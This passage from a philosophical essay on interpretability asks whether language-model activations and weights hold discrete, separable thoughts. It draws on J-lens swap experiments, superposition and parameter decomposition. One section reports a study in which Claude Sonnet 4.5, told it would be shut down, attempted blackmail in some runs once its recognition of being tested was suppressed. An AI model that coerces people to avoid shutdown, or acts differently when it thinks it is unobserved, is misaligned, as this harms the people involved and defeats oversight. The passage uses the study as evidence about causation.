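Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, concedes that the components of a sum don't occur when the sum does, and says this distinguishes Smolensky's networks from classical systems. But Guarini denies that decomposition is arbitrary. One could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", but a classical system's wiring makes it divide the sentence at the spaces. Similarly, a tensor-product network's wiring makes it divide sums into fillers and roles. If the network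 holds the vector for "Jack loves Jill" and receives the vector for Jack as a query, it returns the vector for the role of subject. The network can therefore process a thought according to its structure without containing a separate copy of each part.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that an engineer could just as well wire a network so that it could represent one thought only if it could also represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that this is true of connectionist networks in general but not of Smolensky's design, in which the same operations build every thought from the available fillers and roles.

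Guarini's answer to the decomposition problem is the most useful of these replies for occurrent thoughts. On this answer, the right parts are the ones the rest of the network uses, so the activation alone needn't determine them. But Guarini discusses networks whose designer chose the fillers and roles. Since nobody does this for a language model, researchers have to find out by experiment which components its later layers respond to.

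### Changing one part and holding the rest fixed

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. The experimenter changes one component in a running network, keeps the rest of the activation as it was, and checks whether the output changes in the way one would expect from the component's content. A change in output isn't enough by itself, because almost any large disturbance will cause one. If removing the "spider" component made a model produce nonsense, that would be little evidence that the model had been using the component to represent spiders.

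In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues intervene by exchanging two J-lens vectors, each tied to one word. Let V be a matrix with the two vectors as its columns and **h** the activation. The exchange has two steps:

**c** = V⁺**h**

**h**′ = **h** + V(σ(**c**) − **c**)

Multiplying **h** by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives **c**, the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to **h**. σ then exchanges these amounts. Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (1, 0, 5). The amounts are 1 of "spider" and 0 of "ant". Dot products would have given 1 and 0.6, because the directions overlap. After the exchange, the activation is (0.6, 0.8, 5), which has 0 of "spider" and 1 of "ant". The 5 stays the same because the exchange doesn't change anything perpendicular to both directions.

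With superposition, an experimenter can hold the rest only approximately fixed. If the same activation also had a feature for "picnic" with the direction (0, 1, 0), the exchange would raise that feature's reading from 0 to 0.8. Swapping two features therefore slightly disturbs the readings of every other feature whose direction overlaps with theirs.

Interventions also make it clearer what it means to remove a thought, which was a difficulty for Clark's counterfactual test. If replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activation changes the output from a fact about spiders to the matching fact about ants, then the amount of "spider" in the activation made a difference. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that only the whole activation was a cause, but the same reasoning would imply that the individual notes of a chord have no effect on the ear, because only the total air pressure acts on it.

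### Spiders, ants and countries

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token position, the model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6.

Another swap changed a planned rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The model wrote "morning" in place of "coming" before it reached the rhyme, so the component affected more than the word it represents.

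They then ran the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. A swap counted as successful if the answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. This is what one would expect if the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. Another possibility is that the "spider" vector simply includes a little of "8", and the "ant" vector a little of "6", so that the swap changes the answer directly, without the model working out how many legs an ant has. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth.

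A thought that someone can reason with should also have different effects in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, replacing the "France" component with the "China" component, in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. They then tested swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions per category and twelve source-target pairs per function. Of the 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when they doubled the amount subtracted and added.

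Swaps mostly failed when the original concept had been weak in the J-lens. Countries were strongest and swapped most reliably, while number words were weakest and swapped poorly. The model may handle small numbers without using J-space, or its representation of "three" may not match the J-lens vector for the word. A failed swap is therefore poor evidence that a thought has no effects. The double-strength result is also weaker evidence than the ordinary one, because doubling the strength may push activations beyond the range in which the model normally works.

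### "Spanish", readable but idle

Common sense also requires that a thought can be present without having an effect. Alice wanted to send e-mail when she went to see her assistant, for example, but that wish didn't cause her to go. Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing this with short passages that were obviously in a particular language but never named it. For each passage, they asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, and say whether the passage switched languages partway through. In each task, they swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another language across the tokens of the question. The results below are for a Spanish passage, with French as the replacement.

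| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, if the model had been relying on this component, the swap should have hidden the inserted French sentence, because the model would have processed the surrounding text as French too. Over eight passages, the answers to the direct question and to the questions that depended on the language matched the swapped-in language on nearly every trial, while the continuations and the detection of inserted sentences hardly changed. Yet the name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often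 in all four kinds of task.

So "Spanish" was readable throughout but affected only some of what the model did. Ramsey and colleagues thought nobody could tell which of a network's stored beliefs affected a given output and which didn't. The result also shows that a list of readable contents can't serve as a list of reasons. A thought log based on the J-lens would include "Spanish" during the continuation, although changing it there made no difference.

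The comparison with Alice is imperfect because her wish to send e-mail had nothing to do with why she went. The model, however, continues in Spanish because the passage is in Spanish, so information about the language must affect what it writes. A closer comparison is a fluent speaker who thinks "this is Spanish" while conversing in Spanish. The speaker needs that thought to name the language, but not to choose the next verb.

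### Whether the content is also somewhere else

The result could also mean that the model represents the language twice. One representation is in J-space and drives reports and reasoning, while the other is outside it and drives continuation. If so, the content "Spanish" still affected the continuation, even though its J-space representation did not.

A second experiment, on line length, makes this reading plausible. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages whose lines broke at a regular width and exchanged every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, at all token positions. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when it was asked for the length of a line, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. But when it only had to continue the text, it broke the line in the usual place. No numbers appeared in the J-lens during that task, although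 placing the break correctly requires some information about length. For this task, at least, the model used length information that was outside J-space as the J-lens measures it.

To compare the two parts directly, Gurnee and colleagues returned to two-step questions. For each unspoken concept, such as China, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a sum of 25 J-lens vectors (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. Across 90 prompts, swapping it for another concept's J-space part made the model give the other concept's answer 61% of the time, about the same as the 60% for ordinary J-lens swaps. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time.

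The remainder might have had its effect by causing later layers to write the new concept into J-space. The researchers tested this by repeating the swap while holding the concept's J-space part at the values it had in the undisturbed run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%. So for two-step questions, most of the content was outside J-space, but that part had little effect except through J-space.

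This counts against the rival reading for two-step questions, but it doesn't extend to the Spanish case. Gurnee and colleagues ran the split test on questions that need an intermediate concept, a kind of task J-space was already known to affect. A test of the Spanish case would split a vector for "Spanish" in the same way and swap only the remainder while the model continues the passage. If the model switched to French, two components would carry the same content but have different effects.

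The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so a simpler possibility is that the model took the language for its continuation from the passage's own words. In that case, "Spanish" at the question's tokens had no effect on the continuation because the model was using "Spanish" at the passage's tokens. Repeating the test with the swap at every position, as in the experiment on line length, would distinguish between the two explanations.

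### Two reasons for the same conclusion

Clouseau's case is harder because the hotel and the train each support the same conclusion. An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similar structure. The model played an e-mail assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive is about to shut it down. It had two reasons not to attempt blackmail. It often recognised the situation as a test, and it considered blackmail wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 of 180 afterwards.

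Recognising the test therefore made a difference in roughly 7% of runs. In the others the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds. Removing the recognition can't show whether it had no effect in those runs or contributed to a refusal that would have happened anyway. This is Stich's objection to Clark again, since taking away one sufficient reason reveals little if the other can replace it.

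A network allows a further test that nobody can perform on Clouseau. Suppose a model draws his conclusion with both "hotel" and "train" active. An experimenter could remove "hotel" while holding everything that "train" contributes to later layers at its value in the original run. The conclusion should survive if "train" had been contributing enough by itself, and disappear if "train" had been idle, since it could not now take over. Gurnee and colleagues used the same method when they held the J-space part fixed. It would be hard to find everything that "train" contributes, especially if its effects mix with those of "hotel" in a nonlinear step.

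### What a successful swap leaves open

A network may not itself use a direction that an experimenter can use to control it. The J-lens needs particular care because its vectors are constructed to be the directions that most affect which words a model outputs. The method therefore almost guarantees that exchanging "soccer" for "rugby" changes which sport a model names, but it offers no similar guarantee for the finding that exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs in the model's answer.

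A swap can mislead even when it has exactly the predicted result. Suppose a small invented network has an activation with three entries, which is (1, 0, 1) for spiders and (−1, 0, −1) for ants. Its output is the third entry plus twice the second, where 1 means "eight legs" and −1 means "six legs". The first entry has no effect, and the second is always 0 in ordinary use, so the third alone determines the output there.

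The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) doesn't involve the third entry. A probe along it separates spiders from ants perfectly, with readings of 0.71 and −0.71. Changing the spider activation to have the ant's reading along this direction turns it into (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes −1, or "six legs". The probe and the swap both succeed only because the direction combines an entry that tracks the animal with one that affects the output, and in ordinary use neither entry does both.

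The split test would also give a misleading result. The difference between spiders and ants has a part along this direction and a remainder. Swapping the first part changes the answer, as above. Swapping the remainder gives (0, 1, −1), and the output stays at "eight legs". One would conclude that the remainder does nothing, although it contains the only entry that the network ordinarily uses.

Nothing suggests that Claude works like this, and the country swaps make it less likely. For a single misleading direction to give the right capital, language and continent, the part that normally has no effect would have to change each of those answers correctly. But the example shows that we can't tell from the 61% and 28% alone which part of an activation the model relies on when nobody intervenes.

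The second entry of every activation in the invented network is 0, so the network would never produce (0, −1, 1), which is one sign of trouble. Experimenters can avoid such states by replacing a whole activation with one from another prompt. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The replacements took effect at the same depths, which supports the order the J-lens suggested. But replacing a whole activation changes everything the activation carries, so this method can't isolate one component from the others.

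## How many thoughts one network can hold at once

Even replacing a whole activation changes only one of the many vectors that a transformer computes for a text. Ramsey and colleagues wrote that a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time, which is true of Network A, whose four hidden units take on new values with each input. But a transformer has a vector for every token position at every layer, so a model with 60 layers computes 60,000 vectors for a text of 1,000 tokens. The number of thoughts it can have at once therefore depends on how many contents one vector can carry and on which vectors make up one occurrent state.

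### Positions that stay available

Token positions share information through a process called attention. At each layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of trained weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and the key of every earlier position. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model adds up the values in those proportions:

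output = s₁**v**₁ + s₂**v**₂ + s₃**v**₃ + …

Suppose a model is reading Clouseau's evidence. The position that mentions the hotel has the key (2, 0), and the one that mentions the train has the key (0, 2). Ignoring all other positions, a query of (1, 0) from a later position gives scores of 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the result is mostly the hotel's value. A query of (1, 1) gives both positions a weight of ½, which adds half of each value into a single vector. The hotel and the train can therefore stay in separate vectors until a query from a later position combines them.

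The model computes each key and value once and normally stores them while it works on the text. Ramsey and colleagues refused to count hidden-unit patterns as standing beliefs partly because the patterns are brief. Stored keys and values last longer, and those from the start of a long conversation can still affect the answer at the end. Unlike the weights, however, they disappear when the conversation is over. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares them to a proposed form of human memory in which temporary synaptic changes hold an item without sustained firing until a cue reactivates it.

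Attention at layer 30 of a later position can draw only on what the model computed before layer 30 at earlier positions. If the model concludes at layer 50 of one position that the butler is lying, layer 30 of the next position can't use that conclusion. The model can get around this limit by writing the conclusion down and reading it back.

What a model is thinking "now" could be the content of one vector at one layer and position, everything the model computes at the current position across all layers, or all of that plus the stored keys and values. Clock time doesn't settle which is right, because a model usually processes a prompt's positions in parallel but writes its answer one position at a time, and the same text gives essentially the same vectors either way. The third option is too broad because it includes stored material the model isn't using. The second is closest to the ordinary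 idea of an occurrent thought, because it leaves that material out and includes the steps from a question to its answer. But superposition is a problem for single vectors, so it matters which of these a given experiment measured.

### The superposition catastrophe

In 1986, the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described a problem now known as the superposition catastrophe: when several overlapping patterns are active together, it can become impossible to tell which ones they are. Suppose a network represents four words with these patterns over four units:

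| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Hotel | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Train | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Butler | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Village | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

"Hotel" and "train" together give (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do "butler" and "village". Each word is clear by itself, but the combined pattern doesn't show which pair is active. This differs from the binding problem, where the features are known but it is unclear which ones belong together.

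A network can avoid the catastrophe by giving each word its own unit. If one unit stands for MONICA and another for JOEY, both can be active alongside a third name without ambiguity. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues proposed that some neurons in the cortex may respond so selectively because this avoids the catastrophe. They trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another and so can keep information active, to hold several words at once over the same units. The network learned units that each stood for a single letter or word, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words at once.

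The need to hold several contents at once may produce discrete carriers even if nobody designs them. But in 2006 Botvinick and Plaut built a recurrent network that recalled lists of letters using distributed patterns, so not every such task requires selective units.

*Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) examines when a network learns units that respond selectively to individual items. The network had 200 hidden units and had to recall lists of up to nine words, each made of three sounds. When trained on only 30 of the 1,000 possible words, it could recall lists of familiar words but failed badly on new ones. When trained on 300, it could do both, and it had learned units for individual items. In these simulations, selective units therefore accompanied the ability to recall unfamiliar words, which takes more than keeping several familiar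 words apart.

In simulations reported in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) found that networks under more pressure to avoid the superposition catastrophe did not develop more highly selective units. Martin also found that the class of inputs for which a unit mattered most was rarely the class it was most selective for. So even where selective units appear, they may not carry the contents they seem to stand for.

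Using more dimensions also avoids the catastrophe. In the example, the blend is ambiguous because "hotel" plus "train" minus "butler" minus "village" equals zero. Random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never cancel like this, and 25 active features interfere with one another only slightly. For a large language model, the catastrophe is therefore better understood as limiting how many contents can share a vector than as preventing two from sharing one.

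### Twenty-five directions

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by rebuilding activations from a growing number of them. Adding even a random direction improves the reconstruction a little, so they stopped counting when the next J-lens vector helped less than the next one from an equally large set of random directions. The count was near zero in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, then rose to a median of about 25 and stayed there through most of the remaining layers, though it varied from text to text.

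A second experiment shows why these 25 directions shouldn't be counted as 25 thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words separated by commas, and applied the J-lens at each comma. After the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it consisted mostly of animal words, many of which weren't in the list. It is more plausible that the model was thinking of animals in general, which the J-lens translated into many animal names, than that it was having a separate thought about each animal.

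They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any of the layers where the J-lens gives meaningful results. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any one comma, however long the list became. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including those the model had not yet read. More than 25 words can be present at once because different layers can have different words in their top 25.

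The six unrelated words were also spread over different layers. At a single layer about 79% of the way through the model, only one or two were present. The model was therefore representing one or two of the listed words at a time if an occurrent state is one vector, and about six if it is everything at one position across all layers. Neither number measures what the model could remember, because the keys and values from every earlier word were still available.

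When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared from the readout after a single colour. Words from the same category stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the change of category removed the animals, not the passage of tokens. This is more evidence that the category was the real unit, since its members entered and left the readout together.

However, 25 is probably too low as a count of contents, because J-space leaves out most of an activation, including the line lengths Claude used to break lines. The figure is best read as a measure of how much vocabulary is active.

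In a commentary on this research, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe conscious processing as temporarily selecting one piece of information and making it available to all the brain's specialised processors. Twenty-five active directions seem a poor match for "one piece", while one or two unrelated words at a layer, or a single category with many members, come much closer.

### Two tasks during one sentence

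Whether two contents can share a vector also seems to depend on what the model is doing with them. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy out a sentence while concentrating on either two subjects (citrus fruits and farm animals) or a subject such as citrus fruits and a calculation (3² − 2).

When the model had two subjects to think about, both often appeared at the same token. Partway through the word "crookedly", for example, citrus words alternated with farm animals in the readout. At tokens where one subject was present, the other was present 46% of the time. As a control, the researchers checked for the second subject in a separate run where the model had only that subject to think about. It was present 53% of the time, so the presence of one subject made little difference to whether the other was present. This is close to what discreteness requires, since each could be present or absent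 regardless of the other.

With the sum, however, the answer and the other subject shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. In one example, the subject appeared partway through "crookedly" and the answer at the next word, "on". The model still managed both tasks in most runs, but the answer ranked among the top five J-lens tokens somewhere in the response in 72% of runs, down from 95%.

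So Clouseau could have the hotel and the train in mind at once but still have to reason about them one at a time. A transformer can easily alternate between them, because attention lets it retrieve information from a few tokens earlier. But two subjects and a short sum are much simpler than four premises and a conclusion, and nobody has run the same test on an inference like Clouseau's.

### Half of one country and half of another

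The list experiments used clear words. To see what happens when the input itself is ambiguous, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the vectors for two countries and put the mixture in place of a word in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". If **e**(A) and **e**(B) are the input vectors for the two countries, the mixture is

(1 − α)**e**(B) + α**e**(A)

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied α from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A). At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from its value for B to its value for A. For example, if B's activation is (1, 0) and A's is (0, 1), an activation of (0.7, 0.3) is 30% of the way to A.

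In the early layers, this share rose smoothly with α, so an input that was 30% country A gave an activation roughly 30% of the way to A. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. The shift from smooth to abrupt happened mostly between 21% and 42% of the depth, and at somewhat earlier layers for the part of the activation in J-space than for the rest.

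An average near ½ could mean that the model represents an even mixture in every sentence, or that it represents A in half of them and B in the other half. To distinguish these cases, Gurnee and colleagues looked at individual sentences at the most ambiguous value of α. In early layers, most of the shares were near ½. Halfway through the model, the J-space part had mostly settled near one country or the other, but in many activations the remainder had not. By the middle of the range where the J-lens works best, both parts had mostly settled.

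This is good evidence that Claude turns a continuous range of inputs into a choice between two contents, much as Llama seemed to treat points around the weekday circle as one of seven days. It is weaker evidence about how many thoughts the model can have at once. The mixture stood in for a single word, and in ordinary text a word names one country, so it makes sense to settle on one. People who can't make out whether someone said "Austria" or "Australia" also tend to hear one of them, but they can still think about both. The measurement also doesn't capture movement off the line between A and B, so it alone would miss a third interpretation. The J-lens results partly rule this out, because from about 38% of the way through the model, at least one of the two countries ranked highly even for the most ambiguous inputs.

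A similar selection occurred with ordinary text. In one test, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It asked the model to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Although the prompt named both strategies, the J-lens strongly showed only the one that suited the outcome, with words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two sets of words in J-space reversed the choice.

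### Many routes in one vector

A language model that reasons in words has to choose a word at each step, which commits it to one line of reasoning unless it later goes back. In a method called chain of continuous thought, the model instead takes its own final vector as the next input, so it doesn't have to commit to one line. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies what such a vector can contain.

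Their task was to decide which of two places someone can reach from a starting point along a network of one-way roads. Suppose roads lead from the station to the hotel and the village, from the hotel to the mill, and from the village to the church. Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can solve such problems by adding up the vectors for all the places it has found so far:

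**t**(c) = (sum of **u**(v) for every place v within c steps) / √n

Here **u**(v) is the vector for place v and n is the number of places in the sum. The first step gives the station, the hotel and the village, each with a reading of 1/√3, or 0.58. The second step adds the mill and the church, and all five places then have a reading of 0.45. When asked whether the church or the harbour is reachable, the network outputs "church", because the church has a reading of 0.45 and the harbour has a reading of 0.

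To take a step, the network uses its current vector as a query. The first layer has already labelled each road with its start and end, so attention in the second layer can pick out every road that starts at a place in the vector and add the place where it ends. A final filter removes weak entries and gives the rest equal weight. Each place in the vector therefore has its own effects. For example, removing the village after the first step would keep the church out of the second vector, but not the mill.

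Here one activation clearly has many contents that are separable and act independently. But this isn't superposition in the narrow sense, despite the paper's title, because the proof assumes that the vectors for different places are perpendicular. That requires at least as many dimensions as places, and it means the contents are active together without interfering.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model with 768 dimensions on problems that took three or four steps. Reasoning in continuous thoughts, it solved nearly all of them. The same model reasoning in words solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer model reasoning in words solved 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The two-layer model's continuous thoughts had higher dot products with reachable places than with others, as the proof suggests, even though training had shown it only the best route for each problem.

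However, the trained model favored some routes over others. At the first step, it gave roads from reachable places an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other roads. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while roads on the best route received 2.23. So the model seems to have searched broadly at first and then concentrated on one route, without dropping the others entirely.

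*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation of why training produces this behaviour. It analyses a simplified two-layer transformer and shows that, under mild assumptions, a measure of how strongly the model follows its local search stays bounded during training. This bound lets the model balance following the most promising route against exploring others, so several routes remain in the vector.

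These routes compete only as plans, since a traveller can't take two roads at once. Their contents, "the mill is reachable" and "the church is reachable", are both true, and a vector that carries both could equally well be one thought about a set of places.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) studied a case closer to real rivals. It found that ordinary pretrained language models can perform several distinct tasks at once when the prompt contains examples of each. For example, a prompt might mix English-to-French and English-to-Spanish translations, then give a new English word. The model can assign a high probability to both translations, although it can write only one next. Larger models' output probabilities matched the mixture of tasks in the prompt more accurately. The paper also found evidence that the models internally mix the vectors for the individual tasks.

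The model had to work out both translations to give them high probabilities, so it seems to have carried out two computations and left the choice between their results until the end. One could describe this as a single state of uncertainty about which language to use, but that description leaves out the computation of both translations.

These results don't contradict the test with blended countries. A model gains little from treating one word as two countries, but it can lose the right answer by dropping a route too early. If that explains the difference, the number of alternatives a network keeps depends on its training and the task, so no single experiment will give a number for all networks.

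### Three targets in a monkey's memory

Brains also seem able to keep several items separate in one pattern of activity. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a 2022 experiment by Xie and colleagues in which monkeys saw three of six targets in a hexagon light up one after another. After a delay, they had to look at the three in the same order. During the delay, activity in the prefrontal cortex divided into three nearly perpendicular subspaces, one each for the first, second and third target. Within each subspace, a position in a plane corresponded to one of the six places.

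This arrangement avoids the superposition catastrophe without a separate neuron for each item. It also preserves order, because a target has a different pattern when it comes first than when it comes second. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, such subspaces are active simultaneously, so the whole sequence is present at once. But the subspaces are not fully independent, since correlations between the neurons reflect the structure of the task even while the animal rests. A transformer could do the same task with less need for such subspaces, because each target would have its own token position and attention could retrieve the targets one at a time.

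## Whether stored beliefs come apart in the same way

A transformer can represent the hotel and the train separately, at different token positions, but it stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Ramsey and colleagues based their argument on this sharing. Researchers have since learned to separate the contents of activations even when those contents share every unit, which raises the question of whether similar methods would work on weights.

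### Many associations in one matrix

One way to store knowledge in a weight matrix is as associations between keys and values. The key is the vector that serves as a cue, and the value is the vector the matrix should return. Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them afresh for each text, whereas these are fixed by training. To store one association, the network multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key, as Smolensky did to bind fillers to roles. The products form a grid, written **vk**ᵀ. To store three associations, it adds three grids:

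M = **v**₁**k**₁ᵀ + **v**₂**k**₂ᵀ + **v**₃**k**₃ᵀ

Multiplying M by the first key returns each stored value in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the cue:

M**k**₁ = (**k**₁ · **k**₁)**v**₁ + (**k**₂ · **k**₁)**v**₂ + (**k**₃ · **k**₁)**v**₃

Suppose the keys are the three directions at 120 degrees for "hotel", "train" and "butler", and the values are "closed", "cancelled" and "lying". The dot products of "hotel" with the three keys are 1, −½ and −½, so the cue "hotel" returns "closed" minus half of "cancelled" and minus half of "lying", or **v**₁ − **v**₂/2 − **v**₃/2. An activation with only "hotel" active gave the same three numbers as readings. If the values are perpendicular, the same remedy also works, and a ReLU applied to each value's reading leaves only "closed".

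The worst failure can also occur with stored beliefs. If all three keys had the same value, say "suspicious", the sum would be **v**(**k**₁ + **k**₂ + **k**₃)ᵀ. The keys add up to zero, so the matrix would contain only zeros and store none of the three suspicions.

### Everything at once

So far, weights and activations behave alike, but they differ in how many terms are in the sum. An activation might have 25 active features out of a million possible ones, while a weight matrix contains all its stored associations, whatever the model is doing.

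Suppose a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns stores a million associations between random keys and values of length 1. If we cue it with one key, the reading for the right value is about 1, with a typical error of √1,000,000 / 4,096, or 0.24, compared with 0.08 for an activation with 25 active features. With an error of 0.24, about 2% of the wrong values would read above ½, which is roughly 20,000 false positives for a single cue. Training can improve on random directions, and later layers can remove some of the error, but the matrix is much more crowded than the activation.

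Another problem is that even an uncrowded matrix may not show which associations the network learned. Suppose a two-by-two matrix stores only two associations, from "hotel" (1, 0) to "closed" (1, 0) and from "train" (0, 1) to "cancelled" (0, 1). The result is the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. Storing an association from (0.71, 0.71) to itself and another from (0.71, −0.71) to itself would give the same matrix, so we can't tell from its four numbers which pair the network learned. The first description is better if the network receives "hotel" and "train" as inputs and never an equal mixture of them, but we learn this from the inputs rather than the matrix.

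A single activation is just as ambiguous as a weight matrix. Sparse autoencoders resolve the ambiguity by comparing billions of activations, each with only a few active features, to find the directions that recur. A trained network has only one set of weights, so there is no such collection to compare. Someone with complete lists of keys and values could look for the smallest set of pairings that adds up to the matrix. But the keys are themselves activations, so listing them would again require knowing which inputs occur.

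Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) provides a real example from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It multiplies out the model's matrices to find the direct effect of every token and feature on every other, which gives about 331 million "virtual weights". For the token "IN", as in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest direct weight to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight is a side effect of fitting 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, like the unwanted half of "cancelled" in the answer about the hotel. Anyone reading the model's knowledge directly from its weights would rank this association first for "IN".

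The researchers could tell it was spurious because they had measured the virtual weights' effects on real text. Removing the 70% with the least effect barely changed the model's predictions. Removing 99%, which left about as many weights as the original model had parameters, made the predictions much worse. The researchers suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units for describing this model and that better ones would give a shorter list.

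### Splitting weights by what each input needs

Parameter decomposition relies on a different form of sparsity. Everything a network has stored is always present, but the method assumes that the network uses only a small part of it for any one input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single direction in the space of all the network's weights implements it. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output when the network uses the fact, but removing that part of the weights should make no difference when it doesn't. This is close to the discreteness that Ramsey and colleagues required of a belief.

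Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, learns a set of components that add up to the original weights. Training favours simple components and requires a few of them to reproduce the output on each input. They tested it on toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew. One represented five features in two dimensions and another represented 40 in ten. Standard matrix factorisations could find at most two parts in the first and ten in the second, while the new method found a component for every feature. The components pointed almost exactly in the right directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, but were about 11% too short in the smaller network and 7% in the larger.

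In a harder case, a network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The method again found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function. Braun and colleagues then switched off half of the components at a time. The output changed only slightly if they left on the component for the active input, and changed a great deal if they didn't. In this small network, stored items that shared neurons could mostly be active or idle separately.

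The method takes a lot of computation because each component is as large as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) avoids both problems. It splits each matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to another, as a single stored association would. Small additional networks learn to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on.

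Allowing every combination of idle pieces matters for discreteness. Removing two pieces that cancel each other out could leave the output unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. A test that only switched off all the supposedly idle pieces at once would wrongly count both as idle. The stochastic method recovered the known parts of all the toy models that Braun and colleagues had used, and of two harder ones.

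### From toy models to language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found two pieces in the first layer that were active only for Bryant's name and one that was active only for "Woods". Suppressing the directions in the original model that matched one athlete's pieces made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, but had little effect on whether it named the other athlete's sport.

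After Christensen and Smith suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods. A person who had forgotten that Woods plays golf could hardly do that, so the case is less like Henry forgetting only where the keys are than it first appears. They seem to have suppressed an association from a key (Woods) to a value (golf), while the belief, if there is one, also includes a link from golf to Woods. Their decomposition also had to account for only two sentences, so it can't show how either association relates to everything else GPT-2 has stored.

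Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. Besides removing random combinations of supposedly idle pieces, their method searches for the combination whose removal would do the most harm and trains the decomposition to withstand it. The resulting decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Giving the method room for up to eight times as many pieces left the number in use roughly constant, whereas methods that decompose activations kept splitting their features into narrower ones.

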